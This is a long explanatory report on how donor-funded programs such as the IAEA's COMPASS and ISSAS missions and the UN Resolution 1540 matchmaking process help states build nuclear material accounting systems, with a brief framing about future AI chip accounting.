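# Donor-Funded Nuclear Safeguards Capacity-Building: What Lasted, and What AI Chip Accounting Could Learn

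## What a state nuclear accounting system does and who pays to build one

Nuclear safeguards are the inspections and other measures that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an organization linked to the United Nations, uses to check that countries keep their civilian uranium, plutonium and thorium out of weapons. These checks depend on each country's own records. A country that has promised not to build nuclear weapons must record what nuclear material it has, where it is and who holds it, and the records must be accurate and detailed enough for an outsider to check. The national rules, records, measurements and checks used to do this make up a state system of accounting for and control of nuclear material (SSAC). The state or regional authority responsible for safeguards (SRA) runs the system and reports to the IAEA.

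Many governments cannot set up such a system alone, so for decades richer governments and international organizations have paid for training, advice and equipment. That experience may also be relevant to AI chips, because a country that hosts large data centers might one day have to keep a similar verified record of its advanced AI chips and need similar help.

### Where the duty comes from

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, recognizes as nuclear-weapon states the five countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2024), a report from the US Congress's audit office, counts 186 other parties. Article III requires each of those 186 states to accept IAEA safeguards on all its nuclear material. Each state does this through a comprehensive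 safeguards agreement with the agency.

The model for these agreements is the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), known as INFCIRC/153. Paragraph 7 requires the state to "establish and maintain" an SSAC, and requires the IAEA to verify that system's findings, partly through its own measurements. Paragraph 31 adds that the IAEA must make full use of the national system and avoid duplicating its work. The IAEA is therefore closer to an auditor than to a bookkeeper. According to figures in Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026), the agency carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in the field across 191 states in 2025, an average of about sixteen visits per state. With so few visits, it could hardly keep the accounts itself. Between visits, it relies on the state's own records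 and on cameras and seals.

The US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy that works on nonproliferation, says a state's declarations must be correct and complete. A declaration is correct if the types, quantities and locations it lists match reality, and complete if the state has left nothing out. An SSAC mostly helps with correctness. A government that hides an enrichment plant will not enter it in the ledger, so the IAEA needs other tools to find it.

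### The eight measures in paragraph 32

Under paragraph 32 of INFCIRC/153, an SSAC rests on material balance areas. A material balance area is a defined place, such as a reactor or one section of a fuel plant, where staff can count or measure everything that enters, leaves and stays. Within that structure the state must provide for eight measures, "as appropriate":

- (a) A measurement system, to establish how much material a site has received, produced, shipped, lost or otherwise removed, and how much it still holds.
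- (b) An evaluation of how precise and accurate those measurements are. Scales drift and samples vary, and somebody has to put a number on the error.
- (c) Procedures for differences between shipper and receiver. If a fuel plant records a shipment of 100 kg and the buyer weighs 99.8 kg, the two sites have to review the gap.
- (d) Procedures for taking a physical inventory, in which staff go and look at, count or weigh what is present instead of reading it off the books.
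- (e) Procedures for estimating material that nobody has measured, such as powder that settles in ducts or solution that clings to the inside of pipes.
- (f) Records and reports showing the inventory of each material balance area and every change in it.
- (g) Provisions to ensure that staff operate the accounting procedures correctly.
- (h) Procedures for sending reports to the IAEA.

Kovchegin (2013), in *Developing a nuclear material control and accounting system in Russia*, quotes only (a) to (g) and uses them to assess Russian regulations. A purely domestic system can do without reporting to the IAEA, but any serious accounting of nuclear material needs the other seven measures.

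A country's Subsidiary Arrangements, the technical document it negotiates with the IAEA alongside the agreement, determine how much of the list it must put into practice. The deadlines are the same for every country on the full regime. The first report, covering all nuclear material in the country, is due within 30 days of the end of the month in which the agreement takes effect. After that, the state reports inventory changes within 30 days of the end of the month in which they happened, and sends a full material balance within 30 days of each physical inventory. Sites must keep their records for at least five years. These tasks are clerical, and a small office can miss the deadlines without trying to hide anything.

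### The material balance

The central calculation compares what should be there with what is there. The difference is material unaccounted for, or MUF:

$$\text{MUF} = \text{beginning inventory} + \text{receipts} - \text{shipments} - \text{ending inventory}$$

A material balance area in a plant that processes plutonium might start a period with 500 kg, receive 120 kg and ship 100 kg, so its book inventory is 520 kg. Staff then stop the process, clean out the equipment as well as they can, measure everything and find 518.5 kg.

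$$500 + 120 - 100 - 518.5 = 1.5 \text{ kg}$$

Is 1.5 kg of missing plutonium alarming? Nobody can tell from that number alone, because all four quantities on the left are measurements and each carries an error. Paragraph 30 of INFCIRC/153 accordingly asks the IAEA to state MUF together with its limits of accuracy. Suppose each of the four measurements has a standard error of 0.5 percent of its value, and suppose the errors are independent. They then combine as the square root of the sum of their squares:

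$$\sigma = \sqrt{2.5^2 + 0.6^2 + 0.5^2 + 2.6^2} \approx 3.7 \text{ kg}$$

Two standard errors either side of 1.5 kg gives a range from about -5.9 kg to 8.9 kg. The plant may have lost nothing, or it may have lost 8 kg, which is the IAEA's "significant quantity" for plutonium, roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make a bomb. If the plant measured ten times better, to 0.05 percent, the MUF would still be 1.5 kg, but the standard error would fall to 0.37 kg and the range would narrow to between about 0.8 kg and 2.2 kg. Measurement error alone would then be an unlikely explanation, and somebody would have to find out whether the material is stuck in a pipe, a clerk made a mistake or a person took it.

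The problem is harder at larger plants. If every quantity in the example were ten times larger, with the same 0.5 percent error, the standard error would be about 37 kg, more than four significant quantities. This is the main reason large plutonium plants worry specialists more than reactors do. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion* argues that the IAEA should not let newer inspection methods crowd out basic accounting at declared sites, and gives particular attention to these plants.

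Systematic errors are also harder to handle than independent ones because they accumulate. If the scale that weighs incoming material always reads 0.5 percent too high, the example plant shows 0.6 kg of false MUF every period, which adds up to 7.2 kg after twelve periods. Someone stealing a little each period would leave much the same pattern. Evaluators therefore look at the series of MUF figures over the years as well as each figure, and INFCIRC/153 requires sites to keep separate estimates of random and systematic error.

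### Counting items and measuring bulk

Most of this difficulty disappears with item accounting, which is used when the material comes in discrete objects. A fuel assembly for a power reactor, for example, is a sealed bundle of rods with a serial number. Staff count the assemblies, check the numbers and inspect the seals. The expected difference is zero, so even one missing assembly is a finding, with no statistics needed. Bulk accounting covers powders, liquids, gases and loose pellets. Staff have to weigh this material or analyze it in a laboratory to determine every quantity, and some MUF is normal.

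Kovchegin describes how the Soviet Union used one accounting method for both fuel assemblies and bulk materials such as powders and solutions. Plants assigned each processing step a standard allowance for irretrievable losses. If the gap between inputs and outputs stayed below the sum of the allowances, nobody investigated, and nobody measured the real losses. Accounting from documents works for fuel assemblies, which staff can count reliably and protect with tamper-indicating seals. It fails for powders and solutions, because anyone who knew the allowance knew how much could go missing unnoticed.

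An item count confirms that an object is present but not what it contains, which has to be taken on trust from whoever measured the material before sealing it. Still, a country that only receives finished fuel needs far less measurement capability than one that makes fuel. Kovchegin points out that most Russian agencies outside Rosatom, the state nuclear corporation, hold only items, and expects that most countries in any global accounting system would too. Whether a country holds only items is one of the first things an aid program needs to establish, because it determines whether the country needs a laboratory or mainly a good register.

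### Three jobs that aid programs mix

The IAEA uses a state's accounting to check whether the government that signed the safeguards agreement is diverting nuclear material. INFCIRC/153 gives the objective as the timely detection of diversion of significant quantities. Inspectors therefore treat the state's records as claims to test, so the system has to produce reports on time in a fixed form and let outsiders compare them with the material.

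When accounting is used to guard against theft, the suspect is usually an employee rather than the government. The government and the site manager need to detect a loss sooner than a periodic inventory allows. The IAEA's *Use of Nuclear Material Accounting and Control for Nuclear Security Purposes* gives guidance on this use of accounting at individual sites. Russia is a useful case because, as a nuclear-weapon state, it has no comprehensive safeguards agreement and so built its system mainly for its own purposes. The features Kovchegin picks out in the 2012 revision of the Russian rules include uniquely numbered seals on the most attractive material and, in some situations, a requirement that two people be present whenever anyone handles it. Neither measure does much to stop a government from diverting its own plutonium, because the people who carry them out work for the government.

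Physical protection means guards, fences, locks and alarms. These keep people away from nuclear material but do not count it, and Paragraph 32 does not require them. The Soviet Union had extensive physical protection, and its security services watched nuclear workers closely, but its plants could not determine from measurements how much material they held. The opposite also happens, such as when a university reports every gram correctly but keeps the material in an unlocked cupboard.

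Aid programs mix the three because the same seal can serve an inspector and a site manager, and the same ministry often handles all three. The American program in Russia combined protection and accounting in its name, material protection, control and accounting (MPC&A). But a new fence does not improve a state's reports to the IAEA, and spending on "nuclear security" may do nothing for the SSAC. Judging whether aid worked requires knowing which job the money was meant to support.

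### The usual weaknesses

The IAEA's *The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2019* (2020) found that national laws and regulations did not cover all safeguards matters in about a quarter of states, ten of which had at least one nuclear facility under safeguards. According to U.S. Department of Energy guidance, the duties to measure nuclear material, take inventories and keep records are normally set out in the legal framework. Without that framework, a company has no legal obligation to provide its uranium records when an official asks for them.

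Some states had no SRA at all. Others had one that lacked power, independence from the operators it oversaw, money or technical skill. In 20 states with at least one facility, the authority had limited ability to check the operators' figures and did little more than forward them. Among states with so little nuclear material that a simplified protocol applies, a quarter had no contact person who answered the IAEA.

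Late and missing paperwork was common. Most states have also signed an additional protocol, which gives the IAEA more information and wider access. In 2019, 23 states with a protocol in force sent none of the declarations it requires, and 16 of them had never sent the first one. Poor measurement was rarer and occurred in more advanced countries. At 21 material balance areas handling bulk material, the IAEA saw evidence of bias, poor measurements or poor accounting practice, and the balances showed statistically significant material unaccounted for (MUF) or related discrepancies. It found no indication of diversion in these cases and did not regard any of the weaknesses as a proliferation concern. The weaknesses do take up inspectors' time and leave questions open for longer.

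A donor can deliver a better scale within months and can take a week or two to teach an official how to fill in a report. But only the recipient country's parliament or cabinet can give an authority the legal power to overrule a state-owned operator.

### From a few kilograms to a power reactor

Over half of the states with safeguards agreements have hardly any nuclear material. They may hold some depleted uranium that shields hospital equipment, and a few laboratory samples. Such a state can add a small quantities protocol, which suspends many of the agreement's detailed procedures. The original 1974 version suspended most of them, including the initial report on what material the country had. In 2005 the IAEA's board replaced it with a stricter text that restores the initial report and the agency's right to inspect. A state with an existing or planned nuclear facility cannot use the new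 version.

As of June 30, 2025, 86 states were on the revised text and 13 on the original, out of 191 with agreements of any kind, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). The IAEA no longer draws any safeguards conclusion for the states on the original text. *Agenda item 5(c): The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2025* (2026), from the Australian Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna, repeated this point and urged those states to change.

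A state with only small quantities of nuclear material still needs an SSAC. NNSA (2020) lists the essentials: an authority with real responsibility, an initial report giving locations, users and uses, updates when something changes, answers to the IAEA's questions, and access for inspectors. One trained person with a spreadsheet, a legal mandate and a deputy could probably do this work, but the system is at risk if that person leaves.

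A country that decides to build a power reactor has to move to the full regime. It must give the IAEA design information as early as possible before nuclear material arrives, set up material balance areas, report changes monthly and receive routine inspections for as long as the plant runs. Accounting for reactor fuel mostly means counting items, so the measurements are manageable. But the number of people, procedures and deadlines grows, and the authority must now deal with an operator much larger than itself. Saudi Arabia gave up its original small quantities protocol between mid-2024 and mid-2025. Help for newcomers comes partly through reviews of their whole nuclear infrastructure. Yamada explains in *Fulfilling safeguards obligations with IAEA assistance* that safeguards is one of 19 topics in these reviews, so it has to compete with the others for attention.

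### Who pays

Under paragraph 15 of INFCIRC/153, the state and the IAEA each bear their own costs. The IAEA pays for extra measurements that its inspectors request, and refunds the state's extraordinary expenses if it agreed to them beforehand. A state that is not an IAEA member must also reimburse the agency for its safeguards spending there. The paragraph provides no money for a government that cannot afford an SSAC.

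The IAEA has little spare money for this. Its regular budget, to which all members contribute, was about $418 million in 2022, and GAO reports that roughly $161 million of it went to safeguards worldwide. A small number of members added $118.5 million in voluntary cash across all the agency's programs. When the IAEA planned its initiative to strengthen national systems, it expected to finance the work mainly from such voluntary contributions, so whether a state gets help depends largely on whether a donor chooses to fund it.

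Donors have long paid to help states build these systems. In May and June 1980, the US Department of Energy and the IAEA sponsored a course near Santa Fe, New Mexico, on how to design and run a national accounting system. Its proceedings appeared as *International training course on nuclear materials accountability for safeguards purposes*. A government with a few kilograms of uranium in a university store gains little from keeping excellent records, while its neighbors and the big powers gain some assurance. Outsiders therefore have a reason to pay for the system, but the recipient may not keep paying once they stop.

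The main programs differ a good deal in what they set out to do, and only some of them are about safeguards alone.

| Program | Donor | Purpose | Start | Form of aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPASS | 17 states and the European Commission (as of June 2025), through the IAEA | Stronger SSACs and SRAs | September 2020 | Tailored package: advice, training, legal help, equipment, IT support |
| UN Security Council Resolution 1540 | States and organizations that answer requests | Keeping nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from non-state groups | 2004 | Matching of requests with offers of help |
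| EU CBRN Centres of Excellence | European Union | Lower chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | 2010 | Regional centers and joint projects |
| ISCN | Japan | Skills in nuclear nonproliferation and security | 2010 | Courses for officials, based at Tokai |
| INSEP | United States (NNSA) | National authorities able to meet their safeguards duties | Running by 2024 | Long-term advice and workshops |
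| MPC&A | United States (Department of Energy) | Protection and accounting of material in Russia and other states | 1990s | Measurement equipment, software, security upgrades, help with regulations |

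## Finding out what a country lacks and agreeing a work plan

Before a donor funds anything, somebody has to work out what the country lacks, because the remedy for a late inventory report may be a new law or only a training course.

The IAEA does this work through an advisory mission called ISSAS (the IAEA Safeguards and SSAC Advisory Service), which it has offered since 2004. Since 2024 an ISSAS mission has also been the first step in COMPASS, the IAEA's multi-year program of help for national accounting systems and the authorities that run them. (The EU's regional centers use a needs questionnaire.)

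### How an ISSAS mission works

Any state with a safeguards agreement can ask for a mission, even if it has almost no nuclear activity. In its guidelines for these missions, the IAEA (2021) encourages states to ask a year ahead. Six to nine months before the visit, the team leader and a coordinator usually spend two or three days in the country to agree on the scope, the sites to visit and the information that must stay confidential. The country then assesses itself and sends the result and other background material on its laws and systems at least two months before the team arrives. The IAEA's *Guiding Countries in Strengthening their State Systems of Accounting for and Control* dates the criteria for this self-assessment to 2021 and their first use to a mission in Bangladesh in 2022.

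The team has about four to seven members, some from the IAEA and some from outside, and stays for three to seven working days. One member is typically a safeguards inspector, chosen from a different section than the one that inspects the host country. At the national level the team looks at six areas:

- the legal and regulatory framework
- nuclear material accounting, control and reporting
- export and import controls
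- the system the authority uses to manage its information
- the country's own inspections, and how it helps IAEA inspectors do theirs
- resources, recruitment and training

The guidelines include sample questions, such as whether the authority's budget has kept pace with inflation and whether its staff can enter any nuclear facility at any time. Reviewers also check whether the authority is legally separate from the bodies that promote nuclear energy or run the plants.

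A formal recommendation must be based on the country's safeguards agreement or on specific IAEA guidance. The team can also make suggestions, which may draw on its members' own experience, and it records good practices that other countries could copy. The authority should receive a draft report about a month after the visit and has another month to comment. It can correct facts but cannot change the recommendations. The final report, due within three months of the visit, includes an action plan with targets and dates agreed with the state. The IAEA's safeguards training section tracks the plan, and a follow-up mission typically takes place two to four years after the first. The IAEA or the host may pay for a mission, or they may split the cost.

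The report first goes only to the host authorities, its contributors and relevant IAEA staff, and the host decides who else may read it. This probably makes officials more candid, but a neighboring country or a donor deciding where to spend money may never see the findings.

### What a self-assessment misses

A self-assessment costs little, and it makes officials compare their own rules with IAEA guidance before any outsiders arrive. For each area, the country describes how it meets the IAEA's conditions, where it falls short and what it is doing about it, including any money or staff it has committed. But most of the people who write the assessment also run the system it covers.

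An authority may describe its rules accurately and still miss what happens on site. For example, it can truthfully report that its regulations require a physical inventory every year, while staff at a university store copy last year's list without opening the cupboard. Someone has to watch the work on site to find this out. The guidelines set aside a substantial part of each mission for observing practices in use, and the team may go back over the documents, interviews and observations more than once.

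Officials also find it hard to notice that something is missing if they have never had it. A person who has worked in only one small authority may not know that authorities elsewhere run their own inspections or test the operator's figures, so it helps that the IAEA picks team members who between them know several national approaches.

Other gaps are well known inside the authority but awkward for staff to put in writing. If the ministry that promotes nuclear power also controls the authority's budget, staff who wrote this down would be criticizing their superiors. ISSAS reports do not attribute views from interviews to individuals, so the mission team can raise the problem instead. *IAEA SSAC Advisory Service Missions (ISSAS)*, a short note from the Asia-Pacific Safeguards Network (APSN), describes the report as "leverage towards national decision makers". That may be the report's most valuable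 use, since only those decision makers can grant legal powers.

An outside team can also miss things. It stays for a few days, and the host chooses which organizations' staff it interviews. The IAEA stresses that a mission is not a safeguards inspection, so the team is poorly placed to find material that a government is hiding. Some governments may also hesitate to list their failings for the organization that inspects them. Choosing an inspector from another section only partly helps, because the IAEA staff who track the action plan also deal with the officer responsible for that country.

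### From findings to a work plan

A country with too few people to keep its nuclear material accounts may also have too few to act on a long list of recommendations. In September 2020 the IAEA launched COMPASS to provide help over several years. *The IAEA Comprehensive Capacity-building Initiative For SSACs And SRAs (COMPASS)* (Aparo, Derrough and colleagues, 2021) describes the original design, in which the IAEA and the state would assess the needs together and then agree on a package. The package could include training, equipment, legal help and meetings to interest senior officials in safeguards.

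The IAEA's *Progress brief* on the 2024–2026 cycle describes the current process. After the ISSAS mission, IAEA staff and designated national officials turn the recommendations into a work plan with a timetable and performance indicators, which the officials must approve. The IAEA then matches the country with up to three partner states that have suitable experience, and more can join later. A COMPASS officer at the IAEA handles each country and brings in lawyers, inspectors or data specialists as the plan requires. Every quarter the team checks progress against the plan and its indicators and sends a summary to a division director.

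Partners mostly lend people and facilities. During the pilot, the Czech Republic's nuclear safety office gave four webinars, hosted three technical visits and sent an expert to one recipient state. Experts from partner states also helped draft accounting procedures and design national training programs, according to Aparo, Derrough and colleagues (2022), in *The IAEA Comprehensive Capacity-Building Initiative for SSACs and SRAs (COMPASS)*. A regulator who has written such a procedure can probably say which parts operators will resist, which is hard to learn from a manual.

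The quarterly review is internal, so the organization that delivers the help also grades it. The review's usefulness also depends largely on the indicators in each plan. An indicator could record that a course took place or that the authority now sends its reports on time, but only the second would show better accounting.

### The pilot, 2020 to 2023

The pilot covered Guatemala, Jordan, Malaysia, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye and Uzbekistan. It relied on the IAEA and each state jointly assessing the six areas that an ISSAS mission covers, as Mutluer explains in *Working together to meet safeguards obligations*. The IAEA had planned to finish in late 2022 but closed the pilot in March 2023. According to the IAEA's *COMPASS*, it had by then carried out 96 activities, or about 14 per country, under seven work plans.

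The IAEA credits the pilot with "new laws, regulations and/or procedures across the seven States", but does not list them by country. Under that wording, a state that wrote one internal procedure would count the same as one that passed a nuclear law. The IAEA describes the help in more detail than the results. Six of the seven states received training on the legal basis of safeguards and support in reviewing their laws and regulations. Türkiye, which was building its first nuclear power plant, needed accounting training for the plant's staff and training in control of nuclear material for its regulator. The IAEA's summaries do not identify any law, procedure or tool that Guatemala, Jordan, Rwanda or Uzbekistan adopted.

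IAEA staff and outside experts carried out a full ISSAS mission in Türkiye between mid-2023 and mid-2024, after the pilot had ended, so their review could show which of the original gaps remained. The public will learn the answer only if Türkiye releases the report.

Saudi Arabia went from recipient to donor. The IAEA's brief lists it among nine member states that have given money for the current cycle, although the IAEA's August 2025 report does not list it as a partner. It had money when it joined the pilot, so it presumably lacked expertise and procedures, which a needs assessment that looked only at a country's budget would have missed.

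### What Malaysia got from it

Malaysia has given the fullest public account of any pilot state. Its nuclear program is small, with one research reactor, a TRIGA Mark II in Selangor. Nuclear Engineering International's *Malaysia tightens nuclear law* lists the reactor as being under IAEA safeguards. The IAEA's annual inspection in October 2022 took two days, according to a presentation from the Forum for Nuclear Cooperation in Asia (FNCA).

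Nurul Hafiza binti Mohamed Aliasrudin, an assistant director at Malaysia's Department of Atomic Energy, called COMPASS a "game changer" that helped the department identify gaps in how it implemented safeguards. Over two years, she said, the program helped it review its safeguards regulations, develop technical guidelines and license conditions, and improve training for its own staff. The license conditions may be the most useful of these, because a regulator can often use them to hold an operator to specific accounting duties without waiting for parliament. The guidelines may have led to further work, since APSN's *Working Group V* lists a 2023 presentation on a Malaysian plan for nuclear material accounting and control. The presentation's title alone does not show whether the plan came out of COMPASS.

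A larger change came in August 2025, when parliament amended the Atomic Energy Licensing Act of 1984. The Sun's *Malaysia updates atomic energy law after 41 years for nuclear readiness* describes the amendments as the first since the law was passed. The act now covers safety, security and safeguards, according to a science ministry statement carried by Bernama, the national news agency. ThePrint reported that the new requirements include accounting and control systems for nuclear material.

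It is plausible but unproven that COMPASS contributed to the new act. The review of the regulations came first, but the science minister, Chang Lih Kang, gave other reasons for the act. The Star's *Parliament passes Atomic Energy Licensing (Amendment) Bill 2025* (2025) reports him as saying that Malaysia had to prepare for a possible decision on nuclear power after 2030, and that the changes would give it the domestic law it needed to sign international agreements. It still had five to sign and two to ratify. These reasons could have led to much the same bill without any aid program. It is reasonable to credit COMPASS with the guidelines and license conditions, based on the word of the official who worked with them.

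### The 2024–2026 cycle

After the pilot, the IAEA invited applications from all states and selected four, which began in January 2024 from quite different positions. Bangladesh had a nuclear power plant at Rooppur to prepare for. Between mid-2023 and mid-2024, Bolivia gave up its small quantities protocol and brought an additional protocol into force, according to the IAEA. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor, which tracks countries' nuclear commitments, lists Cameroon as still having a small quantities protocol, in the revised form, and Ghana as having given up its own in 2012.

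The IAEA counted 16 activities in the first calendar year. Eight were kick-off events and bilateral meetings, and the other eight all went to two countries.

| Country | ISSAS mission | Help in 2024 beyond kick-off events and bilateral meetings |
|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh | 2022 | Joint review of regulations, accounting training, mock inspection at Rooppur, webinar on management systems, meeting on accounting procedures |
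| Ghana | June 2024 | Two online consultations on writing procedures, briefing on the review of its nuclear law |
| Cameroon | July 2024 | None listed |
| Bolivia | March 2025 | None listed |

The order in the table is also the order in which the countries were assessed. Bangladesh had its mission two years before the cycle started and received five of the eight activities. Bolivia's team finished in March 2025, the fifteenth month of a 36-month cycle, and the guidelines allow up to three more months for the final report. So Bolivia, which had just taken on heavier duties, waited longest to find out in detail what it lacked. Four countries are too few to establish a pattern, and a country with a power plant would probably have received more help whenever it was assessed. Still, the simplest remedy is to complete each assessment before the cycle begins.

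The pace picked up somewhat. The IAEA reported 20 activities between July 2024 and June 2025, a period that overlaps with the first count by six months. That is five per country per year, close to the pilot's average of about five and a half. Neither figure is much of a guide to how substantial the activities were, because a webinar and a mock inspection at a power plant each count as one.

The IAEA planned to devote the second year to implementation and to end the cycle with a final report. It also planned a long-term evaluation of whether the help had a lasting effect on the national systems. The figures to mid-2025 cover only the first half of the cycle, so they cannot show whether the slow start mattered.

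### Tailored help for very few states

COMPASS has taken on eleven states in its two rounds. That is about 6 percent of the 182 states that had to keep an SSAC by the IAEA's count in 2023, when it announced the second group. Many of the others do not need the program, but the IAEA found that about a quarter of states had incomplete safeguards laws in 2019, which suggests that some 45 could use this kind of help. At four states per three-year cycle, reaching 45 would take about 34 years. ISSAS missions on their own have not been much more common, with 24 in 23 countries between 2004 and 2021.

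Ordinary training reaches far more people than help tailored to one country. In the year to June 2025, the IAEA trained more than 358 experts from 147 states. A standard course may cover most of what a state with a few kilograms of uranium needs, but it doesn't include rewriting a country's license conditions or rehearsing an inspection at its new reactor.

No one has compared similar states with and without COMPASS, and nearly all the evidence for its benefits comes from the IAEA or from officials who received its help. The case for tailoring therefore rests mainly on how different the recipients are. Bangladesh and Cameroon, for example, would get little from the same package. The IAEA says a strong national system matters most at turning points, such as when a state plans a new facility, accepts the revised small quantities protocol or brings an additional protocol into force. Because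 COMPASS has so few places, it makes sense to reserve them for states at such a point and to offer other states courses, model regulations and perhaps a short review.

Money is the other constraint. The IAEA added COMPASS to its regular services in 2024 but still pays for it mainly with voluntary contributions, and its progress brief ends by asking member states for more money. The number of partners grew from 14 states and the European Commission in September 2022 to 18 states and the Commission in the brief, yet the second group of recipients was smaller than the first. Half of those 18 states had given money to the current cycle, while others offered only experts, visits or training. This in-kind help is useful, but it does not obviously pay for the IAEA staff who assess each country, write the plan with its officials and keep the work moving. A recipient also takes a risk when it builds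 its schedule around a three-year plan that depends on continued donations.

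## Matching requests for help with donors under Resolution 1540

COMPASS takes only a few countries at a time. A government outside it can ask for help through the committee that oversees UN Security Council Resolution 1540, and dozens of states and organizations have told the committee they are willing to help. The committee passes requests on to possible donors but does not supply aid itself, and each donor decides whether to reply.

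### What the resolution requires

The Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1540 in April 2004 to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from non-state actors, meaning people or organizations not acting under a state's lawful authority. It acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which lets the Council bind every member state. According to the 1540 Committee's *Frequently Asked Questions on Resolution 1540 (2004)*, states must not support such actors in any way, must ban them by law from making or acquiring these weapons, and must control the related materials. The controls include measures to "account for and secure" the materials in production, use, storage and transport, as well as physical protection, border checks and export controls.

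For nuclear material, Resolution 1540 overlaps with the accounting duty in a safeguards agreement. But IAEA inspectors check whether a government is diverting its own material, whereas the resolution requires the government to stop anyone else from diverting it. The resolution applies to all states, including the five recognized nuclear-weapon states and countries outside the NPT. It also makes physical protection compulsory, which paragraph 32 of INFCIRC/153 does not.

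The resolution is much less specific than a safeguards agreement. It requires "appropriate effective" measures but sets no material balance areas or deadlines for inventory reports. The committee, made up of the Council's 15 current members, records what each state has done in a table called a matrix, drawing mainly on the state's own reports. It does not investigate violations. An X means that the state has taken a step or cited a legal basis, not necessarily that it has fully met the obligation. A country could therefore get an X for accounting for a law that nobody enforces. In a background paper for its *2016 Comprehensive Review*, the committee found that most of the nuclear controls added since 2011 were legal frameworks, and that enforcement had not kept up. Recorded legal measures were weakest for the security, accounting and transport of biological materials, which fewer binding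 rules cover.

### One request, step by step

A guide from UNICRI, the UN's crime and justice research institute, sets out what a small regulator should do if, for example, it has no rules on how universities record the uranium they store.

The regulator first has to decide which kind of help it wants. The committee and its experts can help draft a national report, an action plan or the request itself, and can give technical support at national events. For new regulations, training or equipment the regulator needs a donor, so it asks for "matchmaking". It downloads a template and describes the help it wants, the main aim and any related aid it has already had. It also has to name the paragraph of the resolution that the request falls under, in this case 3(a), on accounting for and securing materials. The country's mission to the UN in New York then sends the request to the committee's chair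 as a formal diplomatic note. (A state can also put the request in its national report or action plan.)

The committee publishes requests on its website and sends them to the states and organizations that have offered help. These providers describe their offers on the 1540 Committee's *Voluntary assistance offer template* (2024). It has separate rows for accounting in production, use, storage and transport, and in each row the donor can tick nuclear, chemical or biological material and the type of help, such as training or drafting laws. A donor can therefore offer the help the regulator wants with writing rules for nuclear material in storage. The form also has space for limits on region or language, but no separate field for a budget or a start date. Even if the request and the offer match perfectly, the donor and the regulator still have to agree on what to do.

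An interested donor replies, and the two governments must then settle the scope, cost and dates. The donor delivers the help, and the committee finds out only if one of the governments reports back. In the year to November 2024, two states told the committee how their requests were going, according to the 1540 Committee's *Briefing to the Security Council by the Chair* (2024).

### How many requests found a donor

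By 2016, 59 states and two regional organizations had asked for help through the 1540 Committee. Forty-seven states had registered as providers, but only nine of them had ever responded to a request, as had eight of the 16 registered organizations. The 14 requests made since the previous review had drawn 45 positive responses, or about three each. Most of these referred to a project that was already running or came with conditions, mainly about money. The committee knew of "very few examples" in which a response dealt with what the state had asked for and the help arrived.

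The Stimson Center, a research institute in Washington, had its own database of nonproliferation aid. In the center's study *Match or Mismatch?*, Cupitt and Vecellio (2019) compared the projects and programs in that database with the requests for help with border and export controls on the committee's website. They argued that the main collections of information about this aid gave an incomplete picture of the process.

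The Stimson Center found, in a July 2021 policy paper listed on its *Assistance Support Initiative* page, that formal requests were going unmatched even though hundreds of aid activities were on offer around the world. This is good evidence that a shortage of programs was not the whole problem, but weaker evidence that any particular request could have been met, since a suitable course may be full or open only to another region.

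Providers still outnumber requests in the latest counts. In June 2025 the committee had 33 matchmaking requests from 24 states, according to the 1540 Committee's *Briefing to the Security Council by the Chair of the Committee* (2025), delivered that August. Another 11 states had asked for the committee's direct help with reports or action plans. By November, 46 states and 20 organizations were offering assistance, twice the number of matchmaking requests in June.

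The 33 cannot be all the requests since 2004, because 59 states had already asked for help by 2016. Some of the others may have received help or given up. The chair's briefings in 2024 and 2025 do not separate these outcomes or give a number of confirmed deliveries, so a success rate cannot be calculated from them.

### Why requests went unanswered

Many requests were too vague to act on. Most of those from African states before 2016 covered every aspect of the resolution, so a donor that ran a course on nuclear accounting could not tell from them whether the course would help. The committee published a template in 2007 to address this, but few states used it. The Stimson Center also reports that many governments made only generic statements of need.

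It's a bit unfair to blame the governments, though, because writing a specific request takes some of the expertise they are asking for. An ISSAS report would supply much of the detail for nuclear material, but only if the state has had a mission and is willing to share the findings.

The process is also slow. A request passes from a technical agency through diplomats in New York to other diplomats, who have to find the right agency at home. The committee concluded in 2016 that matchmaking had "clear limitations" in producing a timely response. In an October 2020 memo, the Stimson Center called the existing programs "a confusing maze" for those who need help and a slow and frustrating process for those who offer it.

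Donors also have their own priorities. The aid programs known to the committee's experts in 2016 were concentrated in a limited number of states, while many developing countries got little. The committee acknowledged that some states were committed to meeting their obligations but might not be a priority for any donor. This is probably the hardest cause to remove, because a better request form does not make a country more important to donors.

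Vacancies make these problems worse. The committee can have up to nine experts, but in March 2026 it had six, according to What's In Blue's *Non-Proliferation* (2026). It also had no chair, because Council members were still negotiating who would lead which committee. In 2025, after a similar delay, the chair took office only on May 29. The members then went through six revisions of a work program for that year without agreeing on one.

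The experts' proposals go through a no-objection procedure, so a single member can block them. In November 2025 the United States complained that one member's opposition had kept the experts away from regional meetings. Russia objected to what it saw as attempts to expand the experts' work beyond their mandate. *Resolution 1540 remains as important to international security today*, a UK government statement to the Council, said that "unwarranted objections" were still keeping the experts from outreach events. Officials can learn at such events what a usable request looks like, so the dispute probably hurts the countries that need help more than the members involved in it.

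Finally, nobody keeps a full record of results. The experts knew of several aid programs in countries that had made requests, but in most cases neither the donor nor the recipient had officially told the committee about them. Some requests that look unmatched may therefore have been met, for example by the IAEA or through a bilateral program, but the committee has little means of showing this.

### What the committee changed

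An early remedy was a conference that the committee and the African Union held in Addis Ababa in April 2016, where states that had asked for help could meet bilaterally with possible providers. Twelve of the 16 African states with requests attended. Meeting in person makes up for the vague form because the donor can ask what the official meant.

That year the committee also raised the possibility of a dedicated fund that international organizations could use to run selected projects. The existing UN disarmament trust fund had mainly paid for outreach rather than specific technical projects. A dedicated fund would most help countries that no donor has chosen, since their requests would no longer depend on one government's interest in them.

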